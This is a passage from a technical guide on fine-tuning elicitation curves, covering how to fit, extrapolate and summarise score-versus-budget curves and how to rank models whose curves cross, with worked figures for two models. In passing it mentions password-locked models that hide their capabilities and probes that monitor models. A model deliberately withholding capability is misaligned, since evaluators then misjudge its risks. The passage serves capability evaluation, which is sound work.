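They trained a model with eight billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted a sigmoid to the first half of the run. The second half followed the prediction closely. The sigmoid's limit was 0.645, and the actual curve levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data had a limit of 1.0. When they started the fits at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500, the power law's limit fell to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. Across three repeats of a smaller run, the fitted limit varied by at most 0.015, so they suggest treating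 differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

This is good evidence that an evaluator can extrapolate a stable training run to twice its budget. It is weaker evidence for a curve with six budgets, because Khatri and colleagues fitted about 75 measurements in their longest run. They had also picked a training method that stays stable for a long time, and several alternatives broke down much earlier.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), curves fitted to the first 30% of training steps closely matched the rest. However, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that identifying the sigmoid's limit reliably requires runs long enough to reach it. Cheng and colleagues found that predictions held up well on mathematics but were less reliable on coding and planning, which differed more from the training problems.

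*EdgeBench* (2026) suggests that much of the regularity comes from averaging. It plots the scores of five AI agents against the hours they spend working on a task, with no fine-tuning. When scores were averaged over 134 tasks, a sigmoid fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores up to 12 hours to within one point out of 100. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted the full curves almost equally well. But individual tasks showed long plateaus, sudden jumps and some declines, and the fit got steadily worse as the average covered fewer tasks. An elicitation curve usually covers only one task, so a sigmoid may fit it less well.

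A fitted limit is more believable if it changes little when some data is removed. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) refitted its curve without the last 10%, 20% and 30% of the run, and then 100 times with a random half of the points missing. The limit varied by only about 1%. With six budgets, the evaluator can at least leave out the largest one and try to predict its score. For B, the range of 0.68 to 0.84 contains the true score of 0.74 but is too wide to be of much use.

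### Predicting when a later model will acquire an ability

In 2024, Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning budgets to try to predict how good a model has to be before it can do a task from a few-shot prompt. They used only models that were still too weak to do this. They measured how good a model is by its pre-training loss, which is lower the better the model predicts ordinary text.

With more fine-tuning examples, weaker models can rise above the floor. Write $E(D)$ for the loss at which scores start to rise after fine-tuning on $D$ examples. Snell and colleagues fitted

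$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants for the task. They then set $D$ to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt. They were extrapolating towards less fine-tuning, so the smallest training sets that still raised the score were especially useful.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to snapshots of a model with 3 billion weights and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. On MMLU and school mathematics, the method worked with models that had used about a quarter of the computing needed to score above the floor. On a test of common sense and one of grammar, it needed models that had used about half. The researchers say this falls far short of what developers may need, and they don't know why fine-tuning shifts the starting point. Their work shows that even when a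 model scores at the floor, its response to fine-tuning can help predict how future models will perform.

### Curves that dip or rise late

The formulas above assume that scores never fall, and the best-so-far curve hides any fall by definition. A model that gets worse with more examples therefore looks as if it has levelled off, though the plain scores would show the fall. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama models to answer factual questions from memory. The models did best after 240 examples and up to 14% worse after 1,920. The fall was steepest when the examples contained facts the model didn't already know. At 1,920 examples, an eight-billion-weight model scored 45% after training on such facts and 58% after training on facts it partly knew.

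Small dips are often noise. To check whether a dip is real, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, test whether the largest drop in performance between any two training sizes is statistically significant, correcting for the number of pairs. Six budgets make 15 pairs, so a significance level of 5% becomes 0.33%. By tests of this kind, about 14% of their curves either got worse at some point or improved in an unexpectedly uneven way. That figure may not apply to language models, because the curves come from older methods applied to tables of data. It also varied widely between methods (1.5% for decision trees, 28% for a simple neural network and 58% for one kind of support vector machine).

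Late rises are harder to guard against. Je and Raffel saw several in ordinary fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning can produce extreme ones. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to write programs in an invented language. At first it solved none of the problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding partly correct programs gave some early progress, but this levelled off after about 100 steps, when the model still fully solved almost none of the problems. The researchers then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%.

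*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) explains such plateaus mathematically. Until a model can reliably produce a long solution with every step correct, most of its rewards come from lucky guesses, and it learns little from those.

### What is causing the plateau

A flat stretch may reflect the test, the examples or the training settings instead of the model, and the evaluator can check each of these separately.

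A curve may level off because the test leaves no room for a higher score. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect model will score only about 95%. Yan and colleagues mention datasets so easy that the curve was flat from the smallest training size. To check whether the test is the limit, the evaluator can compare the plateau with the score of an expert or a stronger model on the same questions. The test didn't cause A's plateau at 0.56, since B reached 0.74.

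Poor examples can keep a model's score far below its real ability, as they did with the password-locked models. To check for this, an evaluator can correct the examples, or get them from a better source, and train again at the same budget. B's higher score doesn't show that the examples are good enough for A, because examples that suit one model may be hard for another to imitate.

Testing the model on its own training examples also helps. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this on ten datasets in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* and found that models had not learned about 15% of the examples after training had converged. They trace the failures to missing background knowledge, conflicts with what the model learned in pre-training, contradictions among the examples, forgetting, and too little training on rare patterns. If A fails on many of its training examples, contradictory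 answers and insufficient training are worth checking for. If it gets nearly all of them right but does badly on new questions, it has probably memorised the training examples, and more varied ones may help.

Poor tuning can produce a false plateau. Khatri and colleagues found that one of their early training methods levelled off at 0.52, but computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the limit to 0.61. To check for this problem, evaluators can return to a budget on the plateau and try a wider range of learning rates and more passes over the examples. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of updates, repeating a smaller set of worked solutions gave better results than using more solutions with fewer repeats. A curve based on a single pass at each budget may therefore flatten too soon.

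Reinforcement learning needs an extra check because many common methods train the model on score differences between several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends measuring the share of such problems before a long run and changing the problems if the share is high.

If the plateau remains after all these checks, the most likely explanation is a limit in the model's capability. The evidence for this is stronger if the same procedure can also unlock a password-locked copy of the model.

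### When to stop adding budget

Viering and Loog describe an established method called progressive sampling, which repeatedly increases the training set by a constant factor and stops when the curve becomes too flat. A variant stops when the score is close enough to a fitted limit. Because the fitted limit is least reliable when the evaluator most needs it, using the slope to decide when to stop seems safer for an elicitation curve.

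For models A and B, a reasonable rule is to keep quadrupling the number of examples until two quadruplings in a row each add less than 0.02 to the score and the loss on held-out questions has stopped falling. The evaluator then checks the test, the examples and the settings, and continues with the improved procedure if any change raises the score. A meets the rule at 2,048 examples, since its last two gains were 0.01 and zero and its loss stayed at 1.10. B does not, because its score rose by 0.12 and its loss fell from 1.20 to 0.90, so its next budget would be 8,192 examples. If that costs too much, the evaluator can stop and report that the curve is still rising.

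The test has to be large enough for the rule to work. With 1,000 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.022 if their errors are independent, so a gain of 0.02 can't be distinguished from noise. About 5,000 questions would reduce the standard error to 0.01. Using the same questions at every budget usually reduces it further.

The rule shouldn't apply to a model whose score is still near its floor. Sun and colleagues would have stopped hundreds of steps too early if they had judged their run by its success rate. In such cases, the evaluator should continue to the largest budget anyone is likely to use, and state that budget when reporting a flat curve.

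## Summarising the curve in one or two numbers

Comparing whole elicitation curves is hard with dozens of tasks or models, so evaluators often reduce each curve to one or two numbers. They usually report the score at a fixed budget, the smallest budget that reaches a chosen score, or the area under the curve, which is the average score over a range of budgets. The order of two models can change with the summary used, and their order by area can also depend on how the evaluator scales the budget axis.

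| Summary | Formula | Question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | $f(b)$ | How well does the model do with $b$ examples? | How fast it got there, and whether it is still improving |
| Budget to reach a score | $T(\tau) = \min\{b : f(b) \ge \tau\}$ | How many examples does the model need to score $\tau$? | How far it goes beyond $\tau$ |
| Area under the curve | $\dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\int_0^N f(b)\,db$ | How well does the model do on average over budgets up to $N$? | The shape of the curve and its final level |

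### Score at a fixed budget

The score at a fixed budget is the easiest summary to read, and it suits evaluators who know roughly how many examples the person they are worried about will have. They should choose the budget before seeing the results, because the choice can change the ranking. A scores higher than B with 128 examples but lower with 512.

Comparing models at a fixed budget produces a ranking even when none of them can do the task yet. Whitney and colleagues compared three ways of encoding images of handwritten digits for a small classifier. With 60 training examples, an encoding learned from the digits themselves gave the lowest loss, 0.70, although all three were poor. With 31,936 examples, the same encoding gave the highest loss, 0.13, while an encoding from a network trained on other images gave 0.05. They also measured how many examples each encoding needed to bring the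 loss down to 0.1. On the small dataset, the result was "more than 60" for all three, which doesn't rank the encodings but is less misleading than the ranking by loss.

### Budget to reach a score

The target score usually falls between two tested budgets, so the evaluator can interpolate on a logarithmic budget axis, as for a saturation point. Model A scores 0.45 with 8 examples and 0.52 with 32, so 0.50 lies 0.05/0.07, or 71%, of the way from the first score to the second. The budget is 8 × 4^0.71, or about 22 examples. Model B scores 0.40 with 128 examples and 0.62 with 512, so 0.50 lies 45% of the way, and the budget is 128 × 4^0.45, or about 240 examples.

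| Target score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | at most 8 | 128 |
| 0.50 | 22 | 240 |
| 0.55 | 128 | 329 |
| 0.60 | not reached within 2,048 | 451 |

A's budget for 0.40 is an upper limit, because the score passed 0.40 between zero and 8 examples, and a logarithmic axis cannot show zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids interpolation by taking the smallest tested budget that meets the target. For a score of 0.50, this rule would give 32 examples for A and 512 for B. It is safer than interpolation but imprecise when each tested budget is four times the last.

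Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, a guide to comparing optimisation programs, argue that it is better to measure the budget needed to reach a fixed target than the score reached with a fixed budget. A ratio of budgets has a plain meaning, such as that B needs about 11 times as many examples as A to score 0.50. A ratio of scores usually doesn't, because nobody knows in advance how much harder it is to get from 0.56 to 0.62 than from 0.50 to 0.56. However, the ratio of budgets depends heavily on the target, so "A learns 11 times faster" would be a poor description of the two curves. The ratio falls from 11 to 2.6 at a target of 0.55, and it can't be calculated at 0.60, where only B has a measured budget.

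The target should come from outside the experiment if possible. Whitney and colleagues suggest using the performance an application requires. For benchmarks, they suggest training a large model on all the data and using its loss as the target, which ensures the target is attainable.

### When the model never reaches the target

If a model doesn't reach the target score, the largest budget tested is a lower bound on the budget it needs. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports curves that were still rising when the experiment ended as ">590", because 590 was the largest training set size. Similarly, an evaluator can report A as ">2,048" for a score of 0.60.

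If a model hasn't reached the target score by the largest budget, 2,048 examples, the report should give its score there and whether that score was still rising, along with the lower bound ">2,048". A model stuck at 0.56 and one at 0.59 and rising quickly would both get ">2,048", but the second might need only a few hundred more examples. Entering 2,048 as if a model had reached the target there would make it look better than it is, as would leaving it out of an average over models. A limit estimated from a fitted curve can accompany the lower bound but shouldn't replace it.

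Marosi and Antal give a good example of reporting this separately for each run. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model while withholding the training signal for countries' capitals, then restored it at six stages of training. One copy reached the target from the last three stages with 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the training text that a new model needed. The other needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%. Neither copy reached the target from the three earlier stages. An average over all six stages would have hidden these differences or been impossible to calculate.

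### Averaging over several targets

An evaluator with no particular target score can average the difference in budgets over a range of scores. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, did this for two ways of fine-tuning a small language model to classify text, one with a task-specific prompt and the other with a generic output layer. They measured the area between the two curves over the range of scores that both methods reached, then divided it by the height of that range to get the average difference in training examples. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, the prompt was worth about 750 examples.

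This method gives an average of 6 examples for A and 110 for B over scores from 0.20 to 0.50, using straight lines between budgets as Le Scao and Rush did. B therefore needs about 104 more examples on average. Most of that difference comes from the highest scores in the range, so the evaluator should report the range too. On one of Le Scao and Rush's tasks, the model with the generic layer barely learned anything, so they could give only a lower bound for the prompt's advantage.

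Checkervarty uses a relative target and counts the examples needed to reach half of the total gain on a fitted curve. The study concerns activation probes, small classifiers that monitor a language model's internal activity. Probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies had a median half-gain size of 22 examples, compared with 164 for probes that check whether the model followed its instructions. The language model that wrote the training examples, the model being probed and the detail in the prompt together explained less than 10% of the variation in half-gain size. The final level depended on different factors, which is a good reason to report speed and level separately.

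B reaches half of its observed gain at a score of 0.47, which takes about 199 examples. A reaches half of its gain at a score of 0.38, which takes 8 or fewer. Because the target scores differ, these example counts describe only how quickly each reaches half of its own gain.

### Area under the curve

The usual way to calculate an area from a handful of budgets is the trapezoid rule. It joins neighbouring points with straight lines, so the average score between two budgets is halfway between their scores:

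$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{x_K - x_0}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{f_k + f_{k+1}}{2}\,(x_{k+1} - x_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the position of budget $k$ on the horizontal axis and $f_k$ is the score at that budget. The position is the number of examples on a linear axis and the logarithm of that number on a logarithmic axis. With a logarithmic axis, the average has to start at the smallest nonzero budget.

| Examples | Share of linear axis | Share of logarithmic axis | A's average | B's average |
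|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0.4% | – | 0.325 | 0.210 |
| 8 to 32 | 1.2% | 25% | 0.485 | 0.245 |
| 32 to 128 | 4.7% | 25% | 0.535 | 0.335 |
| 128 to 512 | 18.8% | 25% | 0.555 | 0.510 |
| 512 to 2,048 | 75.0% | 25% | 0.560 | 0.680 |

Weighting the averages by the linear shares gives 0.556 for A and 0.625 for B. Weighting them by the logarithmic shares gives 0.534 for A and 0.443 for B, so changing only the axis reverses the ranking.

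Viering and Loog point out that the area under the curve treats all training set sizes as equally likely, which they call a "curious assumption". On a linear axis, someone fine-tuning the model is assumed to be as likely to have between 1,000 and 1,100 examples as between 0 and 100. On a logarithmic axis, they are assumed to be as likely to have between 100 and 400 examples as between 400 and 1,600. The logarithmic axis seems closer to what an evaluator usually wants, because it gives the early rise some weight, but it still assumes something about who will fine-tune the model.

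The ranking also depends on the range of training-set sizes. If the evaluator had stopped at 512 examples, the linear areas would have been 0.544 for A and 0.460 for B, so A would have led on both axes.

Some researchers choose a compromise between the two axes. Liu, Pavao and colleagues (2022), in *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019*, describe a contest that scored programs by their performance over 20 minutes of training. Their axis, written here for examples instead of seconds, was

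$$x(b) = \frac{\log(1 + b/b_0)}{\log(1 + N/b_0)}.$$

This axis can include zero. It is nearly linear for budgets well below $b_0$ and nearly logarithmic well above it, so a small $b_0$ gives more weight to early scores. The contest set $b_0$ to 60 seconds. The ranking of A and B again depends on the choice of $b_0$.

| $b_0$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 example | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 100 examples | 0.543 | 0.524 |
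| 1,000 examples | 0.553 | 0.595 |

The left end of a logarithmic axis can dominate the area under the curve. Nikulin (2011), in *On the Evaluation Criterions for the Active Learning Processes*, describes a contest in which entrants bought labels for training examples and were scored by this area, on a logarithmic axis that began at one label. On a dataset of 17,535 examples, Nikulin measured performance at one label and next at 51. The stretch between them took up 40% of the axis, although a classifier trained on one label can do little better than guess. On another dataset, Nikulin accidentally submitted the first set of predictions again as the second. Replacing the repeated score with the average of its neighbours would have raised the area from 0.652 to 0.684.

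Nikulin also recalculated the areas using only the first and last scores, and five of the six went up. When a curve rises late, a straight line between its endpoints runs above it, so leaving out the intermediate scores increases the area. Likewise, using only the scores at 8 and 2,048 examples raises B's logarithmic area from 0.443 to 0.48, but lowers A's from 0.534 to 0.505. Evaluators should therefore compare areas only when they tested the models at the same budgets.

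Even a carefully chosen average discards the curve's shape. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares averaging to fitting a horizontal line through the curve, which hides both steady improvement and sudden drops. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) partly avoided this by reporting two numbers for each early language model they tested: its highest accuracy and an average that gave more weight to small training sets. After fine-tuning on comparisons of people's ages, two models both reached 100%, but their weighted averages were 98% and 82%, which showed that the model with the higher average had needed far less training.

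### Normalising the scores

Je and Raffel wanted to compare 30 tasks on which a score of 0.80 could mean very different things. They rescaled each task's accuracy so that the zero-budget score became 0 and the ceiling became 1. The ceiling is the best score thought attainable, which they took to be human accuracy or the model's highest observed accuracy, whichever was greater. If $s_0$ is the zero-budget score and $C$ is the ceiling, their measure is

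$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N}\frac{f(n) - s_0}{C - s_0}, \qquad N = 5{,}000.$$

This formula uses a linear axis, but all the experiments use a logarithmic one because most of the improvement came at small budgets. A reader who applied the formula as written would get different numbers.

Their axis has the same weakness as Nikulin's. If it begins at one example, 46% of its length lies below 50 examples, the smallest training set they tried. A task that reached its ceiling at 50 examples would have an area of 0.77, because the trapezoid rule uses a straight line up to that point. The highest area they report is also 0.770, for reasoning about the order of events.

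The choice of ceiling can change the area considerably. On one test of logical inference, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.39 to 0.74. The area was 0.184 with the human score of 0.92 as the ceiling, and would have been about 0.28 with the model's own best score instead.

A low area can also mean different things. On tracking objects as people swap them, Llama's area was 0.256 because it improved greatly, but mostly at large budgets. On yes-or-no questions about passages, its area was 0.165, but its accuracy only rose from 0.85 to 0.90, so it had little left to gain. With a possible gain of only 0.05, a change of 0.02 between repeated runs would shift the normalised score by 0.4.

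The next table shows A and B normalised in two ways, first with a shared ceiling of 0.90 and then with each model's own best score.

| | A, linear | B, linear | A, logarithmic | B, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.556 | 0.625 | 0.534 | 0.443 |
| From 0.20 to a ceiling of 0.90 | 0.509 | 0.607 | 0.477 | 0.346 |
| From 0.20 to the model's own best | 0.989 | 0.787 | 0.927 | 0.449 |

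Rescaling to the shared ceiling leaves the ranking on each axis unchanged, because both models start at 0.20. Rescaling to each model's own best score puts A ahead on both axes, because this method measures only how soon a model approaches its own limit. A gets 0.989 by this method, although it never answers more than 56% of the questions correctly.

Normalising to the zero-budget score can rank a better model lower, even when the models share a ceiling. A third model that starts at 0.80 and quickly rises to 0.84 would have a normalised area of at most 0.4. That is below A's 0.509 on the linear axis, although the third model beats A at every budget. Je and Raffel's normalisation makes sense for comparing how much different tasks benefit from data, but evaluators comparing models should use the same lower reference for all of them, such as the score from random guessing.

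### Predicting the area from 32 examples

To predict how many examples a task will need, Je and Raffel first turned the area into a full curve. Let $x$ be the position on the logarithmic axis, from 0 to 1, and suppose the normalised score follows $x^p$. The area is then

$$\int_0^1 x^p\,dx = \frac{1}{p+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1 - \text{AUC}}{\text{AUC}}.$$

(They write the curve as $n^p$, with $n$ rescaled in this way.) An area of 0.5 gives $p = 1$, a straight line on the logarithmic axis. A smaller area gives a late rise and a larger one an early rise. Solving for the budget at which the model has a share $y$ of the possible gain gives

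$$n = N^{\,y^{1/p}}.$$

With $N = 5{,}000$, reaching 80% of the gain takes about 78 examples if the area is 0.75, 910 if it is 0.50 and 2,700 if it is 0.25.

To predict the area itself, they use the similarity between the examples' gradients. An example's gradient gives the direction in which the weights should move to make the correct answer more probable. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. If all the gradients point in the same direction, the model should learn most of what it needs from a few examples.

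The procedure first runs the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled questions and keeps the 10% on which the model is least confident. Someone labels 32 of these, and the software computes the median cosine similarity over all pairs. A linear formula fitted to other tasks converts this median into an area. For Llama, the area is roughly 0.31 plus 0.545 times the median similarity.

Je and Raffel tested this by leaving out each of the 30 tasks in turn and fitting the formula to the other 29. The mean absolute error was 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. They call this 8.6%, but it is not a percentage of the true area. Their simplest baseline had an error of 0.391, but it assumes no improvement before 5,000 examples, which hardly anyone would expect. A more sensible guess is the average of the other 29 tasks, which would give an error of about 0.128 based on the areas they list. The method's error is about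 a third lower than that.

An error of 0.086 in the predicted area matters more when the area is converted to a number of examples. If the similarity is 0.21, the predicted area is 0.42 and the model should need about 1,370 examples to get 80% of the gain. The same formula gives about 850 examples if the true area is 0.086 higher, and about 2,000 if it is 0.086 lower.

The predictions could still save money. For a target of 80% of human-level performance, labelling all 5,000 examples at once wasted 3,209 labels on average. Increasing the training set step by step wasted none but took four extra training runs. Starting from the predicted size wasted 748 labels and took one extra run.

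The method also worked on ten further tasks, including four that required written answers, with a somewhat larger error of 0.109. MMLU and a set of medical exam questions didn't meet its assumptions, because the model was still below about 75% of human level after 10,000 examples. These tests show that gradient similarity helps predict which tasks will need more data for a given model, but not that it can predict which of two models will learn one task faster. The conversion formula also differs between models, so an evaluator would need a separate one for A and for B, and would have to measure many full curves to get them.

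### Carrying uncertainty into the summary

With several seeds, the evaluator can calculate the summary for each seed's curve and report the median and range. Averaging the scores first and then reading a single budget off the average curve hides any runs that never reached the target.

Suppose we run A three times. One run reaches 0.55 with 70 examples, another reaches it with 210, and the third doesn't reach it within 2,048. The mean is undefined, but the median is 210, because the missing value must be larger than the other two. We can report this as "median 210 examples, reached in two of three runs". If only one run had reached the target, the median would be ">2,048".

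The number of examples needed to reach a target score is much harder to measure where the curve is flat than where it is steep. If all of A's scores were 0.016 higher, which is one standard error on a 1,000-question test, A would reach 0.55 with about 61 examples instead of 128. If they were 0.016 lower, it would never reach 0.55. B's curve is steep near 0.50, and B would reach that score with 217 examples if its scores were 0.016 higher and 266 if they were 0.016 lower.

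The area is steadier because it averages several scores. When Je and Raffel repeated their experiment with two more seeds, the median change in a task's area was −0.006 for one seed and −0.017 for the other. These changes are signed, however, so increases on some tasks may partly cancel decreases on others.

The evaluator can also use the bootstrap, which means drawing runs at random, with replacement, from those at each budget, recalculating the summary, and repeating this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval. Checkervarty bootstrapped eight draws of training data at each size, but even then plotted intervals for the half-gain size only where they spanned less than a factor of 100. Three seeds allow only ten different combinations at each budget, so their interval would be very rough. Le Scao and Rush instead left out one of four runs for each method and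 took the standard deviation over the 16 combinations. These combinations share most of their runs, so this probably understates the uncertainty. None of these methods accounts for error from the choice of test questions unless the evaluator resamples the questions too.

If the budget counts training steps, the summary can include the steps used by failed runs. Hansen and colleagues imagine someone who restarts after each failure until a run succeeds. Suppose two of three runs reach the target, after 300 and 400 steps, and the third fails after 2,000. A successful run takes 350 steps on average, and a success rate of two in three means half a failure per success on average. The expected total is 350 + 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,350 steps. This calculation doesn't work for a budget counted in examples, because a person can reuse the same examples after a failed run.

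### A minimum report

The two most useful summary numbers are the score at a fixed fine-tuning budget and the budget needed to reach a fixed score. The fixed budget and fixed score should be chosen in advance to suit the decision at hand, and the summary should accompany the scores at every tested budget. The area under the curve is worth adding when there are too many curves to inspect individually, but its axis, range, tested budgets and normalisation should be stated next to it.

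A short report on A and B could look like this, with 128 examples and a score of 0.60 chosen in advance.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score before fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Score with 128 examples | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Examples needed to score 0.60 | >2,048 | 451 |
| Score with 2,048 examples | 0.56, flat | 0.74, still rising |
| Area, plain score, logarithmic axis, 8 to 2,048 examples | 0.534 | 0.443 |

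Evaluators should also report the range across seeds and the number of runs for each figure from a fine-tuned model. For each budget needed to reach a score, they should include how many runs reached that score.

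## Comparing models whose curves cross

Model A scores higher than model B after fine-tuning on 128 examples, but lower after fine-tuning on 2,048. The curves alone aren't enough to determine which model is more capable, because that depends on which amounts of fine-tuning matter in practice. Some comparisons avoid this problem, and others can be settled with only a rough idea of which amounts matter.

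### When one curve is higher everywhere

A model that starts at 0.80 and rises to 0.84 scores higher than both A and B at every budget. It therefore ranks first however the evaluator weights the budgets or values the scores, even if they think going from 0.70 to 0.80 matters far more than going from 0.20 to 0.30.

The evaluator has tested only a few budgets, so the curves could change order between them. Each curve shows the best score so far and therefore never falls, so the tested scores can often rule this out. A scores 0.45 with 8 examples and B scores 0.27 with 32. Between those budgets, A can't fall below 0.45 and B can't rise above 0.27, so A must be ahead throughout. By the same reasoning, A is ahead from 32 to 128 examples (A scores 0.52 at 32, and B scores 0.40 at 128), and B is ahead from 512 to 2,048 (B scores 0.62 at 512, and A scores 0.56 at 2,048). The order can change only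 between 128 and 512 examples, or below 8, where both scores are still close to 0.20.

This assumes the scores are accurate. The smallest margin here is 0.06, nearly three standard errors of the difference between two scores on a 1,000-question test. A margin of 0.01 at one budget would be too small to support a claim that one model is ahead at every budget.

### Deciding how much each budget matters

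When the curves cross, the evaluator has to choose a number $w(b)$ for the importance of each budget $b$. (These numbers have nothing to do with the weights inside a model.) If they add up to 1, the weighted difference between the models is

$$\Delta = \sum_b w(b)\,\bigl[f_A(b) - f_B(b)\bigr].$$

A ranks higher if $\Delta$ is positive, and B if it is negative. The natural choice for $w(b)$ is the probability that the person fine-tuning the model has a budget of $b$, which makes $\Delta$ A's expected score minus B's. The table uses two sets of probabilities.

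| Examples | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead over B | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 | |
| Budgets probably small | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | +0.076 |
| Budgets probably large | 5% | 5% | 20% | 30% | 40% | −0.036 |

The area under an elicitation curve gives each fine-tuning budget a weight that depends on the choice of axis. It's better to choose the weights explicitly.

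If people disagree about the probabilities, the evaluator can report the probability at which the ranking changes. Suppose the only realistic budgets are 128 and 2,048 examples. A leads by 0.15 at 128 and trails by 0.18 at 2,048, so A ranks higher if the probability of the smaller budget is above 0.18/0.33, or about 55%. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 55%.

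A weighted difference treats equal leads as equally important, whatever the scores. If only scores above 0.60 are useful in practice, A's large leads at small budgets don't matter, because A never scores above 0.60. The evaluator should then compare how likely each model is to reach 0.60 instead of averaging the scores.

### Finding the crossing point

The curves cross at the budget where the two models score the same. A leads by 0.15 at 128 examples and trails by 0.06 at 512, so by linear interpolation they cross 0.15/0.21, or 71%, of the way between those budgets. That is about 345 examples (128 × 4^0.714) on a logarithmic budget axis, or about 402 (128 + 0.714 × 384) on a linear one.

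Differences between training runs add more uncertainty. Suppose that the scores on either side of the crossing are averages over three runs.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 128 examples | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Model A, 512 examples | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Model B, 128 examples | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Model B, 512 examples | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

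The evaluator can get an interval for the crossing point by bootstrapping the runs in each row and recalculating the crossing from each new set of four averages. With these runs and logarithmic interpolation, the interval is roughly 300 to 400 examples. The most extreme possible draws put the crossing at 247 and 454 examples, so the curves cross between the two tested budgets in every resample.

With noisier runs, some draws would produce no crossing in that range. The evaluator should report how often this happens, because leaving out those draws would make the crossing seem more certain than it is.

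With only three runs in each row, resampling them gives an interval about a fifth too narrow. The interval also leaves out error from the choice of test questions. If the test happened to favour A by 0.016 at both budgets, the true crossing would be at 310 examples, and if it favoured B by as much, the true crossing would be at 383. An evaluator who resamples the questions too should use the same draw for both models.

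This uncertainty matters little for someone with 300 to 400 examples, since the two models' estimated scores differ by only about 0.02 in that range. If the exact crossing point matters, you will learn more by training both models on about 350 examples than by interpolating better.

### When small budgets matter at least as much as large ones

An evaluator may be unable to give exact probabilities but confident that smaller budgets matter at least as much as larger ones. This can be enough to settle the ranking. Write $d(b) = f_A(b) - f_B(b)$ for A's lead, and add it up from zero to get the accumulated lead

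$$D(b) = \int_0^b d(t)\,dt,$$

which is the area under A's curve up to $b$ minus the area under B's. If $N$ is the largest budget that matters, integration by parts gives

$$\int_0^N w(b)\,d(b)\,db = w(N)\,D(N) + \int_0^N D(b)\,\bigl[-w'(b)\bigr]\,db.$$

The importance $w(N)$ can't be negative. Neither can $-w'(b)$, because $w$ never rises. So if the accumulated lead is never negative up to $N$, the whole expression can't be negative, and A ranks at least as high as B under every weighting of this kind. If the accumulated lead is negative at some budget $c$, giving equal importance to all budgets up to $c$ and none to the rest puts B ahead. The evaluator therefore only needs to check whether the accumulated lead is ever negative.

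Economists use the same two rules to compare risky investments. Being ahead everywhere corresponds to first-order stochastic dominance, and never having a negative accumulated lead corresponds to second-order stochastic dominance.

With straight lines between the tested budgets, the accumulated lead for A and B is as follows.

| Examples | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 1,046 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
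| Accumulated lead of A | 0.9 | 6.7 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 0 | −141.2 |

B overtakes A at about 402 examples, but the total area under A's curve stays larger for some time after that. At 512 examples, A's area is still ahead by 43.2. From there, B gains 0.06 per example at first and more later, so after another $x$ examples it has made up $0.06x + 0.12x^2/3{,}072$. This reaches 43.2 when $x$ is about 534, which is about 1,046 examples in total. So if nobody will have more than that, A ranks higher under every weighting in which smaller budgets matter at least as much as larger ones.

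Conversely, B ranks higher under every weighting that gives larger budgets at least as much weight as smaller ones, provided the largest budget is between 1,046 and 2,048 examples.

The figure of 1,046 is approximate. It would be about 900 if A's scores were all 0.016 lower and about 1,230 if they were all 0.016 higher. Logarithmic interpolation between the tested budgets also gives about 900. The rule also depends on how the evaluator values the scores, unlike a comparison in which one curve is higher everywhere.

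Whether small budgets matter more may depend on whether they are measured in training steps or examples. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power and skill for more, and that a few thousand extra steps cost little. They think good training data is more likely to be scarce, noting that the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. On this view, there might be more reason to treat larger budgets as less important when they are measured in expert-written examples than when they are measured in steps.

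### A crossing between two safeguards

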